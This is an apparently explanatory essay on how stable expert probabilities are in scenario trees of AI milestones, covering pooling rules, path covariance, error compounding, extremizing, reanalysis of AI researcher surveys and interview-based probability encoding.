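# How stable are expert probabilities in scenario trees of AI milestones?

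## Scenario trees, branch probabilities and the meanings of stability

A scenario tree is a diagram of possible futures that starts from the present, called the root, and splits at a series of forks. The branches at each fork are mutually exclusive outcomes that together cover every possibility, so each path from the root to a tip describes one complete future. In scenario trees about artificial intelligence, the forks are usually rates of progress or particular milestones, and each branch needs a probability. Past data rarely provide these probabilities, so researchers ask experts, and planners use the answers. How much planners can rely on them depends partly on how much those answers would have changed if the question had been worded differently, put to other experts, or asked in a different month.

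### A tree with two forks

A small scenario tree might have three branches, for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) presented these three scenarios to economists and several other groups. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all the five-day jobs, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid one, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous researchers can compress years of research into months or days. Progress could easily be slow in robotics and rapid in software, so respondents had to judge which scenario would fit best overall, which keeps the branches mutually exclusive.

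The scenarios describe what AI can do but leave open how far people use it, so the rapid branch can fork again on whether AI research becomes largely automated. "Largely" needs a threshold. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners revisit their assumptions once AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, and the example can use that figure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) instead forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. That is a different event, so it could properly have a different probability.

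Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first fork has slow progress at 40%, moderate at 35% and rapid at 25%, and that if progress is rapid, the chance of largely automated research is 60%. Each of these is a branch probability (or branch weight), the probability of taking one branch given that the world has reached the fork. At the first fork this condition makes no difference, because every future passes through it. But the 60% is a conditional probability, written P(automated | rapid), and applies only in worlds where progress was rapid.

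The path probability of a route is the product of the branch probabilities along it:

P(rapid and automated) = P(rapid) × P(automated | rapid) = 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15.

The other three tips have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, and the four sum to 1. The overall chance of automated research could be higher than 15%, since labs might also automate their research in a moderate world, where this tree has no fork.

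Multiplication also compounds small shifts. If a reworded survey lowered the 25% to 20% and the 60% to 45%, the path probability would drop from 15% to 9%, a cut of two fifths, though neither branch probability fell by more than a quarter. The problem is worse in longer trees. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, and allowed that 10% to be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. An event two steps down could therefore qualify with only a 1% chance overall.

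### Why anyone asks experts

Unlike the risk of a house fire, the probability that the late 2020s will lead to automated AI research can't be estimated by counting past cases. Sarma and colleagues call the arrival of human-level AI unprecedented, which limits the value of historical analogies, and they add that the field has few resolved forecasts against which to calibrate new ones. They do see predictive signal in trends such as the growth of computing power, but someone still has to judge what such a trend implies for the odds of "rapid" against "moderate". Elicitation is the planned procedure for getting people to state such judgements as probabilities.

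Policymakers are the most obvious users of expert probabilities. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a recurring survey, LEAP, for which they deliberately recruited the people policymakers would be most inclined to consult. Expert probabilities can also be used in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses how to assign a probability to each basic claim in such an argument. One of these claims is that the developer will take the system offline within a day if the main safety claim becomes false. Estimating its probability requires a forecast of whether executives would follow the emergency protocol when doing so costs the company money. The paper proposes expert elicitation for this purpose.

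### Who answers

Respondents in this literature often include AI researchers, including staff at AI companies, who know the systems best; economists, who study growth and how technologies spread; and members of the public, who mostly serve as a comparison.

The fourth kind, superforecasters, are chosen for their track record instead of their subject knowledge. Most of those in LEAP finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). It is less clear whether they forecast better than specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting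 Research Institute, which runs LEAP, gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

AI systems may become a fifth kind. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters did better than a team of ten AI bots, but by a margin well within chance. The later forks of a tree need conditional forecasts, however, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay from November 2026, describes a test about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. AI systems would still be useful for studying stability, because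 a developer can wipe a bot's memory and ask it the same question again, which is impossible with a human expert.

### From several answers to one, and what gets lost

A tree has room for one number per branch, and a panel supplies many. A pooling rule is the formula that reduces them to one. Three imaginary experts are enough to show that the choice matters (figures in per cent):

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
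|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 100 |
| Expert B | 35 | 55 | 10 | 100 |
| Expert C | 15 | 25 | 60 | 100 |
| Mean | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |
| Median | 35 | 25 | 10 | 70 |

The mean gives the weights of the example tree, including 25% for the rapid branch. The median for that branch is 10%, but the medians across branches do not add up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues, who report medians for most questions, use averages for scenarios. A third rule converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 17% for the rapid branch. The group's probability of rapid progress therefore depends on the rule used to combine the forecasts, even when the three people's individual forecasts stay the same.

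The pooled 25% also hides how the panel arrived at it. Three experts who each said 25% would produce the same figure, and so would a panel in which a quarter of the members were certain of rapid progress and the rest certain against it. In the first panel all the uncertainty is inside each expert's head. In the second there is none inside anybody's head, and the whole of it is disagreement. For a yes-or-no outcome the two parts separate neatly:

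total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the p's between experts.

With A, B and C at 5%, 10% and 60%, this comes to 0.126 + 0.062 = 0.188, so disagreement accounts for about a third of the uncertainty. Real panels may be more divided. Across the LEAP questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, for instance through low, middle and high estimates, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

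If C resigns, the mean for rapid progress falls from 25% to 7.5%, whereas a resignation from the panel where everybody said 25% leaves the mean unchanged. A divided panel's pooled figure is less stable because it depends on who happened to reply, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the panel was divided.

### Seven tests of stability

"Stable" can mean at least six things when it describes the weight itself, and a weight may pass one test and fail another.

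1. Wording. The same event, put in different words, should get the same probability, and when it does not, the change is a framing effect. Sarma and colleagues report that framing alone, within one definition of human-level AI, can shift expected arrival dates by ten to fifteen years. Changing the definition is another matter, because the experts are then forecasting a different event.
2. Division of the tree. Suppose the researchers split the moderate branch in two, with and without capable household robots. Nothing about rapid progress has changed, so its 25% should survive. If it slips to 20%, the weight shows partition dependence: it varies with the number of categories on offer.
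3. Repeated asking. Retest stability is how closely a person's answers agree on two occasions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale, to 264 experts and superforecasters for a second time after nine months. Some 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that. Movements in opposite directions partly cancel, so an average can look calmer than the people behind it.
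4. Rounds of discussion. In a Delphi round, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise. Weights from the first round and the last can differ, and agreement at the end may reflect shared information or mere conformity.
5. Panels. A second panel, drawn from another profession or simply made up of other individuals, might give other weights. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small next to the disagreement inside each group, which makes the choice of individuals at least as worrying as the choice of profession. Of the 4,866 experts they contacted, 147 completed the survey, about 3%.
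6. Pooling rules. In the example tree, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and the median put the path to automated research at 15%, about 10% and 6%.

The seventh test is whether a plan based on the branch probability changes when that probability does. Suppose an agency would pay for a monitoring programme if the probability of the path to automated research were above a cutoff of 8%, which planners call a switching threshold. Its decision would then depend on whether the estimates were pooled by mean or median. If the threshold were 3%, the agency would make the same decision under every pooling rule, even though the pooled probabilities differ.

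Planners set their own probability thresholds for acting on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers who accept identical forecasts may still act differently because they have different aims, constraints and tolerance for risk. They also advise planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible and consequential, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan. This is sound advice where preparation costs little relative to the harm, since any credible probability is then high enough to justify it. It helps less when money is short and planners must choose between preparations.

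### Stability is not accuracy

A panel could give rapid progress a 2% probability under every wording, in every month and under every pooling rule, pass the first six tests, and still be badly wrong. Even if rapid progress then occurred, that would not quite prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Accuracy can be judged only over many resolved questions. Stability can be measured much sooner, so people may be tempted to use it as a substitute.

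Good forecasters change their probabilities when evidence arrives, so it is also a mistake to count every change as a defect. Probability theory can be used to calculate how large the change should be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 25% probability, and some early sign has a 60% chance of appearing by next year if rapid progress is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of seeing the sign is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30. If it appears, the probability of rapid progress should rise to 0.15/0.30 = 50%. If it does not, the probability should fall to 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. An expert who stayed at 25% in both cases would look stable but would be ignoring the evidence. Weighted by their chances, the two possible future probabilities average 0.30 × 50% + 0.70 × 14.3% = 25%, the same as the starting probability. A forecaster who uses evidence well should therefore expect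 to change their probability without knowing in advance in which direction.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has revised its forecasts substantially in both directions. At the end of 2025 it pushed back its dates for automated coding and superintelligence, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) reported. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland and colleagues, also of the group, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Shortly before, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They had new evidence, an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic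 was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate.

The size of these revisions alone cannot show whether they come from a good forecaster or a jumpy one. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November revisions, by this group and others, but complained that many of them looked like people repairing an earlier failure to update, because the companies had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, the error was in the stable forecasts before the jump. It also means that surveys taken months apart cannot separate noise from learning unless someone judges how much the news in between should have changed the forecasts. The cleanest measurements of instability hold the news fixed, for instance by asking similar experts differently worded versions of a question in the same week.

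## Theory: how disagreeing experts become one set of weights

In the example tree, the weight of rapid progress ranged from 10% to 25% depending only on the pooling rule. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, review decades of work on pooling rules and conclude that none is best in every case. Some differences between rules arise at a single fork, but others, which can be much larger, appear only when an analyst multiplies branch probabilities along a path.

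### Three formulas

Suppose m experts have each given probabilities for the branches at one fork. The linear pool is a weighted average:

pooled P(branch) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Here p₁ is the first expert's probability for the branch, and the weights w are never negative and sum to 1. With equal weights this is the ordinary mean.

The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds:

pooled P(branch) = c × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₘ^wₘ

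The constant c is whatever number makes the branches sum to 1. At a fork with two branches and equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of odds. With three branches, the two formulas give different results. For the three imaginary experts who gave rapid progress 5%, 10% and 60%, applying the geometric mean of odds to each branch against everything else gives 38% for slow, 34% for moderate and 17% for rapid progress, which add up to only 89%. The logarithmic pool over all three branches at once gives 41%, 41% and 18%.

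Multiplying makes the result sensitive to very small probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, illustrates this with two forecasters, one of whom says 10%. If the other moves from 1% to 0.1%, the mean falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop is appropriate if the second forecaster has good reason to believe the chance is one in a thousand, but not if they just typed a small number. A single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero.

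To get the median, an analyst sorts the answers for a branch and takes the middle one (or the average of the middle two). With two branches, the medians sum to 100% because the person in the middle for one branch is also in the middle for the other. With three or more, different people can be in the middle for different branches. Among the imaginary experts, the medians for slow progress (35%) and rapid progress (10%) come from B, but the median for moderate progress (25%) comes from A and C, so the total is 70%. The total can also be too high. If three experts answer 45/45/10, 45/10/45 and 10/45/45, every median is 45% and the sum is 135%.

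Analysts can rescale the medians to sum to 100%, which turns 35/25/10 into 50/36/14. But the slow branch's weight then depends on how the researchers divided up the alternatives. If they had merged moderate and rapid progress into one branch, the slow branch would have stayed at 35%.

### One path, two experts

A path can have two milestones in a row, such as automated coding and then automated research. Expert A gives the first a probability of 0.8, and the second a probability of 0.8 if the first has happened. Expert B gives 0.2 for each of these probabilities. The path probabilities are 0.64 for A and 0.04 for B, and their average is 0.34.

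An analyst who averages at each fork gets 0.5 and 0.5, and a path probability of 0.25. Both calculations use the arithmetic mean. Pooling the path odds geometrically gives another answer. The odds are 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 and 0.04/0.96 = 0.042, and their geometric mean is 0.27, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.21.

| | First milestone | Second, given the first | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
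| Expert B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Average the paths | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average each branch, then multiply | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool over all endpoints | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Geometric mean of path odds | – | – | 0.21 |

The gap of 0.09 between 0.34 and 0.25 is the covariance of the experts' two branch judgements, a measure of how far the people who are above average at one fork are also above average at the other. A is 0.3 above the mean both times and B is 0.3 below it both times, so

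covariance = [0.3 × 0.3 + (−0.3) × (−0.3)] / 2 = 0.09

and in general

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

If A had said 0.8 and then 0.2, and B the reverse, the covariance would have been −0.09 and the average path probability 0.16. Positive covariance seems likelier for AI milestones, since someone who expects fast progress at one fork will usually expect it at the next.

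If the path has a weight of 0.34 and the first milestone 0.5, the second branch must have a weight of 0.34/0.5 = 0.68, even though the experts' answers to that question average 0.5. The extra comes from a shift in whose opinion counts. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), set out a theorem by Howard Raiffa: when a linear pool is updated on some event by the ordinary rules of probability, each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that expert gave to the event. A's weight after the first milestone is

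(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Elkin and Pettigrew defend the shift with an example about a horse race. Daniel thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, Fang thought it very unlikely, and the newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so his opinion about today's race should get more weight than Fang's. By the same reasoning, in scenarios where automated coding has arrived, A's opinion about what follows should get more weight than B's.

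The choice of pooling method matters far more on long paths. If expert A gives 0.8 and expert B gives 0.2 at each of five forks, averaging the paths yields 16%, averaging the branches 3%, and pooling the path odds about 1%. When the paths are averaged, A holds 99.6% of the weight by the last fork. A linear pool in effect assumes that one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. Under that assumption, four milestones in a row would be strong evidence for A, which is why one optimist can dominate the far end of a tree, though readers may find this alarming.

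An analyst can compute 0.34 and 0.68 only if the records link each person's answers across the forks. If different groups answer the two questions, the analyst cannot estimate the covariance and can compute only 0.25.

### Why no rule keeps everything

Statisticians have mostly compared pooling rules by listing properties that a good one should have. Two of these bear directly on trees.

A pooling method has the marginalisation property if merging branches before or after pooling gives the same result. The linear pool has this property, but the logarithmic pool does not. For example, the two experts' tree has three endpoints: both milestones, only the first, and neither. A gives these 0.64, 0.16 and 0.20, and B gives them 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The geometric means are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56. The first milestone therefore gets 0.44 if the first two endpoints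 are merged after pooling, but 0.5 if they are merged before.

External Bayesianity means that pooling and updating can be done in either order with the same result. The linear pool, which takes the mean of the experts' probabilities, lacks this property. Suppose the first milestone arrives. If the experts update and the analyst then takes the mean, the second milestone gets a probability of 0.5, but if the analyst takes the mean of the original trees and then updates, it gets 0.68. The logarithmic pool gives 0.5 in either order. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) states the underlying property in a form that suits trees: under logarithmic pooling, ruling out some outcomes leaves the ratios among the probabilities of the remaining ones unchanged.

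For forks with three or more branches, the rules compare as follows.

| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median of each branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to 1 | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Marginalisation | Yes | No | No |
| External Bayesianity | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement on a single branch survives pooling | Yes | No | Yes |
| One answer of 0% forces the pool to 0% | No | Yes | No |

The logarithmic pool gets a "No" for agreement because it can change a probability that all the experts share. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give "no rain" 50% and disagree only about whether any rain would be light or heavy. Pooling over the three outcomes puts "no rain" slightly above 50%, whereas pooling over just "rain" and "no rain" would leave it at 50%, so the result depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes.

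McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more outcomes, marginalisation requires a linear pool. A linear pool is externally Bayesian for every possible set of opinions only if one expert has all the weight, so no formula that draws on several experts can have both properties. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that under certain technical conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. In separate work, Genest combined two attractive requirements and found that they too left a "consensus" that ignored everyone but one person. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, later described the whole family of externally Bayesian rules. It includes logarithmic pools whose weights depend on the opinions themselves, but allowing such weights does not make these pools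 satisfy marginalisation.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give a political reason for making the pooled weight of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event, which is what marginalisation amounts to. Whoever sets the agenda then can't shift the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of outcomes. In a scenario tree, the formula therefore adds no partition dependence of its own, although the experts' own probabilities may still show plenty. Dietrich and List also see a political risk in violating external Bayesianity, because someone could influence the result by choosing when to release news.

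There are also good arguments against marginalisation and external Bayesianity. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives the example of a man who asks two professors where Richard Nixon lives and whether he is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial idea seriously, the man would be foolish to ignore that when weighing the same professor's opinion about New Jersey, but marginalisation requires him to ignore it. External Bayesianity rules out the shift of weight from Fang to Daniel.

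Genest and Zidek doubted the tests themselves in their classic review of the field, *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) recounts their objection that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and needn't behave as one person's beliefs should.

A third property, the preservation of independence, fails under both formulas. Suppose A and B each think the two milestones are independent, but A gives the second a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2. The linear pool gives the second milestone a probability of 0.5 overall, but 0.68 once the first has happened. Elkin and Pettigrew regard this as a serious defect, and cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group with such probabilities can be drawn into bets that lose money whatever happens. Dietrich and List are less concerned, at least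 about independence that has no causal basis. For planning, the correlation is probably worth keeping, because the first milestone's occurrence would be evidence about which expert to believe.

None of this makes one rule correct, but a planner who wants path weights and may later merge or split branches has good reason to average the experts' probabilities for whole paths and derive the conditional weights from those averages. Averaging fork by fork discards information the experts supplied.

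### How errors grow along a path

How far multiplication compounds the errors in the branches is easiest to work out in logarithms, because the logarithm of a path probability is the sum of the logarithms of its branches:

ln P(path) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ

Suppose each branch has a typical log error (standard deviation) of s. With s = 0.2, an estimate is typically off by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22. The log error of the path is the sum of the n branch errors. If every pair of those errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the sum is ns² + n(n − 1)ρs², so

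typical log error of the path = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With independent errors ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to s√n. If the same error affects every branch, ρ is 1 and the result is ns. Take five branches of 0.6 each, which give a path probability of 7.8%, with s = 0.2:

| Errors | Log error of path | Typical factor | Range around 7.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.45 | 1.56 | 5.0% to 12.2% |
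| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 0.77 | 2.17 | 3.6% to 16.9% |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 1.00 | 2.72 | 2.9% to 21.1% |

The formula is an approximation. A probability can't exceed 1, so a branch near certainty has little room for upward error. For branches with middling probabilities, the formula is accurate enough to show that the correlation between errors can matter as much as their size.

Independent errors would come from things like a misread question or a slip in one estimate. Shared errors come from a loose definition used throughout the survey, a question format that biases every answer in the same direction, or an expert's temperament. In the two-expert panel, which is the extreme case, A and B each differ from their geometric mean of 0.4 by a factor of two at both forks, so their path probabilities differ from the geometric mean of 0.16 by a factor of four. Recruiting more people helps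 if temperaments vary and cancel out, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes.

### Pushing the pool outward

Averaging experts' probabilities can also give a result that is not extreme enough. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) both explain why using a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. An expert who sees one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Suppose two experts both report 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is 2/3, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* points out. If they saw different flips, the group has seen two heads, and *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* shows that the right answer is 3/4. The mean and the logarithmic pool give 2/3 in both cases.

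Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled probability away from the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = p^a / [p^a + (1 − p)^a]

which multiplies the log odds by a. A value of 1 changes nothing, and the coin with two separate flips needs about 1.58.

Baron and colleagues give two causes for the timidity. The first is noise near the ends of the scale. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert can err upward by only one point but downward by many, which pulls the mean toward 50% but not the median. The second is that each forecaster reasonably moderates their estimate to allow for evidence they haven't seen, although the group as a whole may have seen most of it. This affects the median too. In forecasts of international events, values of a above 1 improved accuracy. A theoretical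 result in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) suggests that this improvement was not due to chance. When forecasters hold different amounts of information, moving the combined probability slightly toward 0% or 100% is more likely to help than to hurt. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls logarithmic pooling followed by extremizing a state-of-the-art method.

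Baron and colleagues' formula pushes probabilities away from one half, which is natural for a yes-or-no question but awkward in a scenario tree. With a = 1.5, it shrinks branches of 40%, 35% and 25% to 35%, 28% and 16%. An analyst can rescale them to sum to 100%, but one half is still not a meaningful centre for a three-way fork.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that forecasts should be pushed away from the base rate rather than from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, even though it is closer to 50%. If the base rate for rapid AI progress were also 10%, multiplying the distance from it, in log odds, by the same factor of 1.5 would raise a 25% weight to 37%, whereas the usual formula lowers it to 16%. Nobody knows the base rate for rapid AI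 progress, so people can dispute even whether the correction should raise or lower the weight.

The case for extremizing also depends on experts knowing different things. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information weakens the case and can reverse it. In the published version, *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, their method made the average less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. AI experts read many of the same papers and benchmark results and disagree mainly about what these imply, although lab employees who have used unreleased models have information that others lack.

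Dietrich and List describe the opposite extreme, in which each expert's evidence is entirely private. The group should then multiply the experts' probabilities, after allowing for what everyone knew at the start. With a hundred experts who each said 60% from a starting point of 50%, this would produce odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to one, but no real AI panel has a hundred independent bodies of evidence.

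Extremizing also requires choosing the size of the factor a. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the factor gives analysts an extra number to adjust, and another discussion, *Aggregating forecasts*, cites a published study that fitted values between 1.161 and 3.921. Those two values would change the imaginary panel's geometric mean of 17% for rapid progress to 14% and 0.2%. Forecasting tournaments can choose a using hundreds of resolved questions, which long-range AI trees lack. An extremized figure is therefore more useful as a sensitivity check than as the main weight.

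### Weighting experts by performance

Equal weights treat the best and worst forecasters alike, which is hard to defend if the aim is accuracy. Dietrich and List distinguish that aim from fair representation, for which equal weights make sense even when competence varies. Researchers could reasonably weight the same answers differently in a survey meant to report what the profession thinks than in a tree meant to guide spending.

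Changing the experts' weights may have little effect on the pooled probability, but the effect is large when the panel is more divided. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the probability of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Cutting the weight of the third, whose work isn't directly on polio, from a third to a fifth lowers the pooled probability from 50% to 46%. With the three imaginary AI experts, raising the weight of the most bullish from a sixth to two thirds raises the pooled probability of rapid progress from 16% to 43%. A few lucky answers on a short test could account for that difference in weight.

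Researchers usually derive such weights from seed questions, whose answers they know or soon will. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, for instance, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked survey respondents four questions about near-term AI events to gauge their aptitude for forecasting. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting near-term events carries over to distant milestones. Lichtendahl and colleagues also quote an older finding by Robert Winkler and Roy Poses that simple averages tend to do at least as well as more complex methods.

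Dietrich and List warn that weights which vary from event to event can break the rules of probability, which limits how freely each expert can be given more weight on their own subject. Suppose one expert gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 20%, 30% and 50%. If the first expert has 80% of the weight on the slow branch, 50% on the moderate and 20% on the rapid, the pooled probabilities are 52%, 30% and 42%, which add up to 124%. In a tree, the weights can differ between forks as long as they are the same for every branch at a given fork. A roboticist could then count for more at a fork about household robots, and a lawyer at one about regulation. The tree would stay coherent, although its path probabilities would no longer be averages of the experts' path probabilities.

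The linear pool also includes a form of performance weighting. When a milestone arrives or fails to arrive, updating the averaged tree shifts weight toward the people who expected that result, as it raised A's weight from 0.5 to 0.8. This requires a record of each person's answers, but no seed questions or adjustable factor.

### What the choice did to the AI researcher surveys

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the clearest example of these choices applied to real AI forecasts. Respondents gave three pairs of year and probability for each milestone. To turn these into dates, the original analysis fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski changed the curve, the pooling rule and the definition of the milestone.

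Adamczewski replaced the original gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through every point, and the aggregate barely moved, even though the gamma had fitted some respondents badly. The gamma has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave 90% for a date 150 years away, but the curve fitted to their answers was at 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Other standard curves and other measures of fit also produced much the same aggregate.

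The pooling rule mattered a great deal. The original analyses took the mean of the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. He also merged two questions that the survey had reported separately, one about machines outperforming people at every task and the other about their doing so in every occupation.

| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
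| Original method, all occupations | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These dates are now three years old and predate much progress, but the comparison between methods still holds. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the median, because part of the change comes from merging the questions. But the last column shows that the median had an effect. If an analyst merges two groups and keeps taking the mean, the 80% date has to fall between the two original dates. Adamczewski's 2103 is earlier than both, and since the curves hardly matter, the median must be responsible.

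For every milestone he plotted, the median probability started below the mean and later rose above it, so the median forecast spanned fewer years. This happened because the distribution of answers changed with the date. For full automation of occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities, and a minority who gave high ones pulled the mean up. For 2080 and 2100, respondents were split between answers near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most thought full automation nearly certain, and the remaining doubters pulled the mean down.

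When experts split into two groups of similar size, the median can be less stable than the mean, despite its reputation for robustness. If 51 people say 5% and 50 say 95%, the median is 5%. If one person then switches from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises by less than one percentage point.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as very low. He chose it partly for convenience, because taking the median of probabilities in each year gives the same curve as taking the median of years at each probability. The mean of the years was unusable because a few enormous answers distorted it. For the number of years until a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000.

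The geometric mean of odds failed as well, because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski tried trimming the extreme answers first, but the result came close to the ordinary mean only when he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%. That is a severe trim, since the survey had asked some people for their 10% and 90% dates.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' earlier survey shows a similar gap between mean and median. They collected 164 complete responses at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked, among other things, when AI systems would collectively be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer for a 50% chance was 50 years, and the mean was 78. Fifteen respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers took to mean "never". A median can include such respondents by ranking them later than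 everyone else, but to calculate a mean, the analyst must either drop them or invent a date for them.

Adamczewski recommends that anyone presenting such a survey show the spread of opinion beside the pooled curve. In his combined figures, the median probability for 2048 is 20%, and the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. Few readers see that range or the results of both survey questions. He found seven academic papers that quoted the 2023 survey's dates for full automation, and six of them gave only the dates for tasks, which are earlier.

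## Interview studies: encoding probabilities and building trees with AI experts

Respondents to the AI researcher surveys typed their dates into a form, and nobody checked what they had in mind. In the 1970s, a group of decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) thought unchecked written answers like these were a poor way to elicit probabilities. They interviewed experts one at a time, usually for 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of the interviews, the discussion before the first estimate took longer than the estimation itself.

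### An hour with one expert

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the group's practice of probability encoding. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) explains its five phases: motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying. For example, an interviewer might need the probability at the second fork of the example tree, that AI research is largely automated by the end of 2030, given rapid progress.

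In the motivating phase, the interviewer explains the task and looks for reasons the expert might give a biased answer. For example, an employee of an AI company may own shares in it, and a safety researcher may have publicly warned that automation is near. The manual advises the interviewer to discuss these incentives openly, point out that a probability is not a commitment, and steer the conversation towards factors outside the expert's control.

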